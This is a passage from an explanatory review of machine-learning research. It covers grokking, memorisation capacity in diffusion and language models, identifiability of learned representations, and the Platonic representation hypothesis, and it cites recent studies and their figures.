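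Near the critical size, both circuits might also end up contributing to the network's output. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy long after fitting the training data. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

However, the critical size can vary between networks. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

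### Later tests and rival explanations

The biggest gap in this account is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as gradient descent's tendency towards large margins, can also favour efficient circuits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that without weight decay, grokking sometimes started and then stopped abruptly because rounding errors in the softmax set the gradients of many examples to exactly zero. Weight decay keeps the scores small enough for training to continue, which may be part of the reason some experiments need it.

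*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five network designs of the same width and found that all of them began to generalise when their typical weight had shrunk to about 0.022. Replacing the ReLU units with a smoother kind brought the network to this level 6.9 times faster but hardly changed the level. To test whether the size of the weights is a cause, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) rescaled them after every step to keep their total size fixed. It concluded that this size determines how long the delay before generalisation lasts. These findings fit the efficiency account and explain when the rule takes over, but not why it is more efficient.

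Too much weight decay can make a network stop fitting its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Some networks only memorised the training pairs, and some learned the rule. Others fitted the training pairs at first but later stopped fitting them. One of these had about ten times as much weight decay as a network that learned the rule.

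*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) explains grokking without two competing circuits. It argues that weight decay makes the learned function more uniform, so that the answers to training examples spread to nearby inputs. It also shows that careful choice of training examples can limit how high test accuracy rises. This may be the same process that Varma and colleagues describe, viewed at the level of the learned function, but their account has the advantage that they used it to predict ungrokking before anyone had reported it.

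Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, instead ask why some networks memorise first while others learn the rule at once. They trained small transformers on half of all the pairs in modular division, and measured how long the same transformers took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks memorised much faster. For the modulus 113, the fitted formula gives a memorisation time of about 3,200 epochs for a network with 110,000 parameters and about 37 for one with 550,000. The time needed to learn the rule fell less steeply with size, so small networks learned the rule before they could memorise, while large ones memorised first.

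The network size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, but differed from it by a consistent amount. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no network of any size would grok reliably above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs. A network can thus learn the same kind of rule without delayed generalisation.

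### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In modular addition, the network can discard the memorised answers because the rule covers every case. Many real tasks have exceptions. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but speakers also have to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study when a network can both learn a rule and memorise the exceptions.

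Each input in their model is a list of *d* independent Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, a fixed linear rule determines its label, +1 or −1. With probability ε, the label is a "fact" decided by a coin toss. The learner isn't told which labels are facts, so the training data are the same as data with label noise. But they judge the learner both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels.

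A linear classifier can't do both well, since the facts have nothing to do with the rule. A kernel method can. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost at right angles, and the kernel then acts as if it had two parts:

- A linear part of strength μ₁² compares different inputs and learns the rule.
- A non-linear part of strength μ⋆² adds to each input's similarity to itself. It lets the method correct the answer for one training example with hardly any effect on the others, much as the weak directions do in benign overfitting.

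For new inputs, the non-linear part has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. With squared loss and an explicit penalty λ, the rule is learned best when

(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is about 0.94 if 10% of the labels are facts. If the kernel's own ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² is exactly 0.94, no explicit penalty is needed, and the method recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as it can. If the ratio is lower, the best λ is above zero, which makes the method forget some facts. If it is higher, the method recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well.

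With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel method's best error on the rule is 20.8%, while the lowest error any method could achieve is 20.1%. The difference matters more with plenty of data, because quadrupling the examples halves the kernel method's error but cuts the lowest possible error to a quarter. It is an open question whether a network that learns its own features could reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

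Farné and colleagues also ran an experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. They trained convolutional networks, froze the representation, and refitted the final layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the final layer that best told cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With the representation from a trained four-layer network, the best final layer still got every car label right, so the representation kept both kinds of information available. But this version of the task may be easier, because cars look different from cats and dogs, whereas nothing in the Gaussian inputs distinguishes a fact from an example of the rule.

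### Two models trained on separate data

For networks that generate images, memorising means reproducing the training images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether such a model has learned something general. They trained two models on sets of faces with no images in common, then started both from the same noise and compared the results. The faces were 80 by 80 pixels, and each model had 7.6 million parameters.

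| Images in each training set | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nearly copies of training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same from both models, and unlike the training images |

With 100,000 images, the result hardly depended on which faces a model was trained on. The same was true for photographs of bedrooms, and for another architecture, which needed only 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. However, the two models trained on different sets of faces sometimes turned the same noise into different faces.

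Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that they are right, because they might share a bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues demonstrated such a bias by scrambling the pixels of every face in the same way. Scrambling loses no information, so an ideal model would remove noise just as well as before, but the trained network did much worse. The networks learn photographs from relatively few examples because their architecture and training suit photographs.

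*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) quantifies the comparison by measuring how much a generated image reveals about which training set the model learned from. The image reveals a lot if the model has memorised its training data, but very little if it has generalised.

### Training time and dataset size

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would reproduce its training images, so it is surprising that large models don't. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) distinguishes the point in training when a model can first generate good images from the later point when it begins to copy. With few training images, the model memorises. With more, it generates good new images for a long period between these points, and stopping training then prevents copying. With more still, the model is too limited to memorise the images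 however long it trains. The 100,000 faces probably belong to this last case, since they contain at least 640 million pixel values, or more than 80 for every parameter of the model.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that the training time before a model starts copying its training examples is proportional to the number of examples, for both images and text. If copying starts after 10,000 steps with 1,000 images, it should start after about a million steps with 100,000. They also trained diffusion models on strings produced by a random grammar. The models learned deeper rules as training went on, so a model stopped early to avoid memorisation may not learn the deepest ones.

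*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that it was hard to find a setting in which a model generated good images and also eventually memorised its training data within a feasible number of training steps. The paper suggests that in most practical cases the data set is so large that training ends long before memorisation would begin.

### How much a language model can memorise

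In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models can store. They trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memory. As they increased the number of sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, could store about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

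Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower limits, since training may not find the best way to store the data. Estimates also vary with the setting. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in their small transformers, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter for the small sets of weights that developers add to adapt a finished language model.

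With real text, a model can predict a passage well without having memorised it, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. As the data set grew, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and their test loss fell. Test loss was highest when the data roughly filled the capacity, another example of double descent.

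When trained on enough text, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so the completions came from general knowledge of the language. However, Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the training data, and a model could still memorise a passage that occurs many times.

Current models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

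They suggest that a model generalises because it runs out of capacity and has to reuse information across many examples. This can't be the only reason. Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 227,000 parameters, and its training answers contain only about 26,000 bits, well below its capacity even at 0.785 bits per parameter. It had already memorised all the answers before it switched to the rule. Song and Ye's smaller networks also learned the rule immediately when they had enough capacity to memorise.

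### Why rules are easier to interpret than stored facts

When a network learns modular addition, researchers can interpret only the part that generalises. Varma and colleagues say they don't understand how the memorising circuit works. They estimate its contribution by subtracting the trigonometric part from the network's scores and treating the rest as memorised.

Discarding the remainder works when the network would do better without it. Nanda and colleagues found that removing it lowered the loss, which was evidence that they had found the right algorithm. In a language model, the remainder may include thousands of facts that the model needs. The same problem appears on a small scale in Farné and colleagues' task, where someone who kept only the linear rule would predict new cases well but lose all the facts. Similarly, a description that accounts for 95% of the variation in a model's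 outputs could leave out every rare fact the model has stored.

A network may also hold the rule and the memorised answers at the same time. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cites work on modular arithmetic with some wrong labels, in which one part of a network followed the rule while another memorised the errors. Farné and colleagues leave open whether large models store facts in particular components, such as the attention heads. If they don't, separating facts from rules will be much harder than it was in these small networks.

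Networks can implement the same rule in different ways. They can solve modular addition with more than one algorithm, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the training method affects how many neurons take part in the computation. The paper also showed that a finished circuit's outgoing weights can be spread more evenly across neurons without changing test accuracy. The number of neurons that matter may therefore depend on the training method rather than on what the task requires.

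## What accurate predictions leave open about internal representations

A test score is evidence about the whole learned mapping, *f*(*x*) = *c*(*h*(*x*)), not about the representation *h* or the head *c* separately. Many different pairs of *h* and *c* give the same mapping, and no test of the outputs can distinguish them, however many examples it uses.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that even deep linear networks can compute the same mapping with different internal representations. These differences affect what a linear classifier can read from a representation, how similar it looks to other representations, and how sensitive the network is to noise.

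### When a property follows from the predictions

By Sevetlidis's general criterion, a property of the representation follows from the learned mapping only if every admissible pair of representation and head that produces this mapping has the property. To apply the criterion, we first have to specify which pairs are admissible, for instance all those that a given architecture can express.

This is little more than a definition of "follows from", but it shows how to challenge a claim about a representation: find one other admissible pair that lacks the property. Sevetlidis has a recipe for building such pairs. Take any network and any quantity *q*(*x*) that depends on the input, and append it to the representation:

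*h*′(*x*) = (*h*(*x*), *q*(*x*)), with the new head *c*′(*u*, *v*) = *c*(*u*).

The new head does not use the added value, so the old and new networks give the same output for each input. Suppose *q*(*x*) records whether a photograph was taken indoors. The new representation contains this information even if the old one did not, so accurate predictions can't show that a network has discarded it. The same argument applies to claims that a representation is compressed, or that it stays the same when the image is rotated.

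Sevetlidis took a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and added information to its 512-value representation. Each test appended one of 39 other attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses. Every smile prediction stayed the same. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from a representation) recovered each added attribute perfectly, as it was bound to, because the representation now contained that attribute directly.

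On the original representation, a probe given one face with glasses and one without ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time. A probe for pointy noses was right 71.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The network's training labels covered only smiles, although its starting weights came from training on ImageNet. Real representations can therefore hold a lot of information that the task doesn't require, and a successful probe does not show that the head uses that information.

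### Similar accuracy, different representations

In practice, nobody attaches a deliberately useless value to a network, so Sevetlidis also compared representations that training had produced. The Waterbirds data set contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and the task is to identify the type of bird. Sevetlidis trained ten networks with each of five methods, one of which was ordinary training. For each of the other four, Sevetlidis chose the settings whose accuracy and loss on validation data were closest to those of the ordinary network.

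| Training method | Test accuracy | Probe accuracy for background | Effective rank | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 | 59.0% |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 | 54.5% |
| Penalty for reacting to image alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 | 63.1% |
| Contrastive (groups images of one class together) | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 | 60.0% |

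Networks whose test accuracies were within 1.3 points of one another differed by a factor of 20 in effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representation varies. The two bottleneck methods made the background harder to read from the representation, but their networks did no better on the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which a network does worst. Results on that group varied by 7 to 12 points between training runs, so the differences between methods could be due to chance.

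These networks did not make identical predictions, so they illustrate the criterion rather than test it. But no one could have guessed from the test accuracies alone which networks had compressed their representations.

Sevetlidis describes three ways to establish a property of the representation that accurate predictions leave open. We can narrow the set of admissible pairs of representation and head, specify a rule that selects one pair (such as the bias of the training algorithm), or measure the representation directly. As an example of the first, suppose we admit only heads that give different outputs for any two different representations. If such a head's output stays the same when we flip an image, the representation must stay the same too.

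### Equal probabilities fix the last layer up to a linear map

The heads of language models and most classifiers are restricted in a useful way. They compute the probability of an output *y* as

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*h*(*x*) · **g**_*y*),

where *h*(*x*) is the last-layer representation, with *M* values, and **g**_*y* is the head's list of weights for *y*. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for all inputs and outputs, their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

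The proof is short. Pick one output as a reference and call it 0. Comparing any other output with it cancels the normalising constant:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(0 | *x*) = *h*(*x*) · (**g**_*y* − **g**₀).

Now take *M* other outputs and stack their differences **g**_*y* − **g**₀ as the rows of a matrix *G*. The log-probability differences for these outputs are then *Gh*(*x*). A second model with the same probabilities must have *G*′*h*′(*x*) = *Gh*(*x*), and if *G* is invertible, then

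*h*(*x*) = *G*⁻¹*G*′*h*′(*x*).

The matrix *G*⁻¹*G*′ is the same for every input, so it is the linear map we were looking for.

The theorem requires a diversity condition, which is that the differences between the output vectors span all *M* dimensions and the representations do too. This makes *G* invertible for some choice of outputs. It also rules out the appended value *q*(*x*), because if the head gives *q*(*x*) zero weight for every output, the differences between the output vectors are zero in that dimension. The condition requires more outputs than dimensions, so GPT-2 can easily meet it, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand values, but a classifier with ten classes and a representation of 512 values cannot.

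An invertible linear map between two representations preserves linear decodability. If a linear probe can read a property from one representation, another linear probe can read it from the other. Suppose one model has two units with values *a* for fur and *b* for size, and another model has two units with values *a* + 3*b* and *b*. A linear probe can still recover fur from the second model by subtracting three times the second unit's value from the first unit's value.

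The second model's first unit responds to both fur and size, so calling it a fur detector would be wrong. Angles and distances also differ between the models. Two inputs with the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model are at right angles and 1.4 apart. In the second model, their representations are (1, 0) and (3, 1), with an angle of 18° and a distance of 2.2 between them. Equal probabilities therefore support claims about what a linear probe can read from the last layer, but not claims about single neurons, angles or distances.

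### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly equal probabilities must have nearly linearly related representations. They proved that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models, averaged over inputs, can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from linearly related. If one model gives the true probabilities, this divergence equals the other model's excess test loss.

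Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Arrange the output vectors around a circle of radius ρ. Each input's representation points closer to the vector of its predicted label than to any other.
2. Build a second model by shuffling the labels around the circle and moving each cluster of inputs along with its label. Each input keeps its angle to its own label's vector but has different neighbours. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.
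3. Increase ρ. Both models become more confident, and the probabilities of all the other labels shrink towards zero. The KL divergence does too, but the representations stay where they are.

In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

The KL divergence weights each difference in log probability by the probability, while the proof of the linear map uses the differences unweighted. Suppose two models assign the same high probability to "truck" for a photograph. One gives "car" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "horse" 10⁻⁹, and the other gives them the reverse. The divergence is only about 0.000007 nats. But the log probabilities of "car" and "horse" each differ by 6.9 between the models, and log probabilities determine where the representation lies.

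Nielsen and colleagues saw similar shuffling in image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest, because the two models' predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1 nats. Ten classes also have little room in two dimensions, and unrelated classes are less likely to be crowded together in a network with hundreds of dimensions.

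Wider networks may partly avoid the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units to classify points in a plane by their angle, using 20 random seeds for each width. Among the networks with over 90% accuracy, the wider ones had more similar representations. Their probabilities were also closer to each other by a stricter measure.

### Distances that do control the representation

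The stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, compares log probabilities instead of probabilities. It rescales them, calculates how much the differences between the two models vary across inputs and across outputs, and takes the largest result. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. The dissimilarity is measured after a linear adjustment that depends on each model's head.

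For a two-dimensional representation, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of 1.55. With 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005. The paper describes the bound as loose.

A sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits after centring them at zero. When this distance is small, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1, provided the logits vary enough in every direction of the representation.

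The sequel also shows how little the KL divergence guarantees. If neither model ever gives an output a probability below τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

For τ = 10⁻⁶, the factor is about 760 million. Guaranteeing a logit distance of at most 1 would therefore require a divergence no larger than about a billionth of a nat. The researchers prove that the 1/τ in this factor cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic terms.

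This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. In an experiment on images labelled with human-readable concepts, linear probes recovered the concepts from the teacher but did very badly on a student trained this way. A student trained to match the teacher's logits preserved the concepts much better. So even linear decodability, which exactly equal predictions would guarantee, can be lost when the student's predictions are only close to the teacher's in KL divergence.

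### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the last. The rest of the network is then a non-linear decoder between the representation and the output, so the proof for softmax heads doesn't apply. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for this case about statistical identifiability, which means agreement between training runs.

Suppose two training runs end with the same outputs. We can translate one run's representation into the other's by passing it forwards through the first decoder and then backwards through the second. If each decoder changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the translation changes it by at most (1 + *L*)². A map that almost preserves distances is close to a rigid motion, which is a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. The two representations therefore match after a rigid motion, with an error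 of at most

*c* √(2*L* + *L*²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the representation (the largest distance between any two of its points), and *c* depends only on the number of dimensions. A rigid motion preserves angles and distances, so this match is stronger than the linear one, but the motion still mixes individual neurons.

The theorem requires a smooth decoder that never gives the same output for two different representations. This again rules out a *q*(*x*) that the decoder ignores, but it also excludes any network whose later layers discard information. The representations must also fill a convex region, so there can be no gaps between clusters.

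The guarantee is extremely weak in practice. In three dimensions, *c* is about 18.8, so if the decoder changes distances by up to 1%, the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the representation. To reduce the permitted error to a tenth of the diameter, the decoder could change distances by at most about 0.0014%.

However, the theorem seems to identify a quantity that matters. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few values and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. The better the decoders preserved distances, the more closely the two representations matched after a rigid motion. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in large networks, but cite evidence that common techniques such as weight decay push networks towards meeting it.

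### From repeatable to correct

If all training runs recover the hidden factors behind the data (structural identifiability), they must also agree with one another (statistical identifiability). But runs can agree without recovering those factors, because they could all learn the same representation that mixes them.

Nelson and colleagues make assumptions about the world to get from agreement to correctness. The factors must be independent of one another and not follow a Gaussian distribution. The process that turns them into data must be smooth and reversible, and roughly preserve distances. For example, when a white square slides across a black image, each small step changes the same number of pixels, so equal changes in position produce equal changes in the image. If the square can also grow, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, and distances are distorted more.

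If an autoencoder also reconstructs its input perfectly, its representation matches the true factors up to a rigid motion and some error. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard statistical method, can remove most of the remaining ambiguity, leaving only the order and signs of the factors undetermined. It searches for the axes along which the values look least Gaussian. This requires the factors to be non-Gaussian, because independent Gaussian values of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so ICA couldn't identify the original axes.

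The researchers tested this on four image collections with known factors. They scored how far each value in the representation reflected a single factor, with 1 as a perfect score. Applying ICA to ordinary autoencoders raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. A score of 0.65 is still well short of full recovery, and these are best-case results because the researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings.

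### A test on microscope images of cells

Nobody knows the true factors behind real data, so Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA helps with a practical problem. Biologists alter a gene in a group of cells, then stain and photograph the cells to see whether anything has changed. Images from different plates (trays of samples) also differ for technical reasons. These differences, called batch effects, can hide or mimic a biological change.

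The researchers took the representation from OpenPhenom, a large model trained to reconstruct partly hidden cell images. They trained a classifier on 80% of the plates to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones and tested it on the rest. They tried four versions of the representation. The scores below are unweighted averages over the six genes they studied, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Representation | Score on new plates |
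|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 |
| Whitened (rescaled to remove correlations and equalise variances) | 0.72 |
| Whitened, then rotated with ICA | 0.73 |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.70 |

The classifier was made of decision trees, which test one value at a time, so it could benefit from a rotation to better axes. An unrestricted linear classifier would be unaffected, because a rotation neither adds nor removes information. ICA improved on whitening alone for all six genes, so its axes were more useful than the ones it replaced. The information that helped to detect altered cells was also concentrated in fewer values. But the gain was small, most of it came from whitening, and useful axes need not be the true biological factors.

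### What it takes for a neuron to match a factor

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study the same question for classifiers. They assume that the label probabilities are a softmax of weighted sums of hidden factors. Let *n*′ be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels. If a perfectly trained network's representation has at least *n*′ dimensions, the part that the head uses is a linear function of the factors, and the rest can be anything.

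With fewer than *n*′ dimensions, the best possible representation is generally non-linear, and linear recovery fails. In experiments with *n*′ = 8, a non-linear network beat a linear one at every size below eight dimensions. With eight or more, both matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

Zhou and Klindt need several more assumptions to show that each neuron encodes exactly one factor. The factors must be non-negative and follow exponential distributions, so that most values are small. There must be exactly as many neurons as factors, and activations can't be negative. Training must also fix the variance of the activations and favour small ones. These assumptions rule out a rotation, because it would make some activations negative. Adding two factors together in one neuron would keep its activation non-negative but raise its average for the same variance, which training discourages.

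The experiments suggest that both the data and the architecture affect whether individual neurons represent single factors. Neurons did so when the factors were sparse and the network could not produce negative activations. They represented mixtures of factors when the network allowed negative activations, and also when it did not but the factors lay on a sphere. In every case, a linear map could recover the factors almost perfectly, so a linear probe would not have revealed the difference.

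### Which ambiguities more data can remove

More examples from the same source reduce uncertainty about the learned mapping and make measurements of a given representation, such as a probe's accuracy, more precise. With unlimited data and perfect training, a softmax model that meets the diversity condition has the same last layer every time, up to a linear map. But real training may approach this limit very slowly, because the map depends on the log probabilities of unlikely outputs. An output with a probability of one in a million in some context appears about once in a million examples of that context. With far fewer examples, it is hard to tell whether its probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

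More examples of the same kind, however many, cannot show that a representation lacks information the prediction head ignores. Showing this requires restricting the head, penalising extra information, or measuring the representation directly. More examples also cannot single out one set of axes from those related by a linear map. That requires an assumption, such as independent factors, or an architecture and objective that favour particular axes.

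Matching the axes to the world requires either assumptions about how the world produces the data or a different kind of data. In the earlier example of landmines photographed only in dry grass, photographs of mines on bare soil could help, but more photographs of mines in dry grass would not.

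## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representation

Many representations can support the same predictions, but training might still arrive at the same one every time, because the architecture and the algorithm also make some representations more likely than others. Retraining a network from a new random start tests whether the data and this inductive bias together determine the representation or whether it also depends on chance. A harder test also changes the architecture, the task or even the kind of data. Simon and colleagues count representations shared across models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain, but how much the models share depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

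### Four ways to compare representations

Neuron 5 in one network has no special connection with neuron 5 in another, so a comparison can't pair neurons by number. A linear fit avoids this pairing by predicting one representation from weighted sums of the values in the other. Mean canonical correlation is a measure of this type.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by how similar each one makes every pair of inputs. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their representations after subtracting the average representation. CKA scores how well the two networks' tables of similarities match, from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's representations doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction can.

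Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the *k* nearest other inputs in each network's representation and calculates the share common to both. The score is the average share across all inputs.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a newly trained linear layer. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point, although the new layer may discard anything the later layers don't need.

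These measures can disagree completely, but CKA and the quality of a linear fit agree when each network represents a photograph by a single number. Both are then the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers.

| Photographs | Network 1 | Network 2 | CKA | Overlap (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats, two dogs, two trucks | Cats 0, 1; dogs 10, 11; trucks 100, 101 | Cats 0, 1; trucks 10, 11; dogs 100, 101 | 0.11 | 1 |
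| Four cats, four trucks | Cats 0, 1, 3, 4; trucks 100, 101, 103, 104 | Cats 0, 3, 1, 4; trucks 100, 103, 101, 104 | 0.999 | 0 |

In the first row, every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but cats are closer to dogs in one network and to trucks in the other. In the second row, both networks have a large gap between cats and trucks, which dominates CKA, but no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both.

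### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data compared to the shadows on the wall.

Huh et al. (2024) compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who stitched a network trained on objects to one trained on places and still got good performance. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

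Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and measured what fraction of those neighbours' captions were among the ten nearest to the picture's own caption in the language model. For each pair of models, they kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Scores were higher for better language models but reached only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

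Their theoretical argument concerns networks that learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs drawn at random. Under ideal conditions, such a network's representation satisfies

*h*(*a*) · *h*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur near each other. Two things that occur together ten times as often as chance predicts have a dot product 2.3 higher than two unrelated things. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, and both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Colours give some support. Similarities based on which colours appear in neighbouring pixels, and similarities between colour words in language models, both roughly reproduce the layout of human colour perception.

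Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the one-to-one condition fails. Huh and colleagues expected this to limit agreement and found that more detailed captions increased agreement.

### Which part survives calibration

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a larger model can get a higher similarity score just because it is larger. In a very wide random representation, any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so each input is similar only to itself. Two such representations have almost the same table of similarities even if they are unrelated, so they get a high CKA score. The effect grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which reached eight in the image-text comparison. Depth also inflates the score, because a deeper model offers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score.

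Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, recompute the best score over all layers, and repeat this hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Calibration reduced the correlation between language models' ability and their linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. After calibration, then, better language models still had more nearest neighbours in common with vision models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

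*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "local" is the wrong word for what survives, because CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in covering the whole data set and in depending on exact similarities. The paper separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole data set but doesn't depend on exact similarities. For each model, the measure links all the items into one network with the smallest total length, and it then counts how many links two models share. After calibration, this score also rose with model size, and it ranked 204 pairs of models almost exactly as neighbour overlap did.

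They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the corresponding distance differed between the two models. A rule that removes about 60% of the weight for a 10% difference cut both scores to less than 40% of their original values. A rule ten times as strict cut them to less than 6%. The scores also rose less with model size. So the models increasingly match in which items they group together, both locally and across the whole data set, but much less in the distances between items.

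### How fine the agreement is

With 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection, so an item's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more items. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car showed cars in the same pose, while those of its caption described the same make of car.

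*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this drop comes at least partly from scale, since a larger collection moves the tenth neighbour closer to each item. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so scale alone cannot explain why the image-text score fell almost to zero. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the image-text score stayed stable. Images and text therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently.

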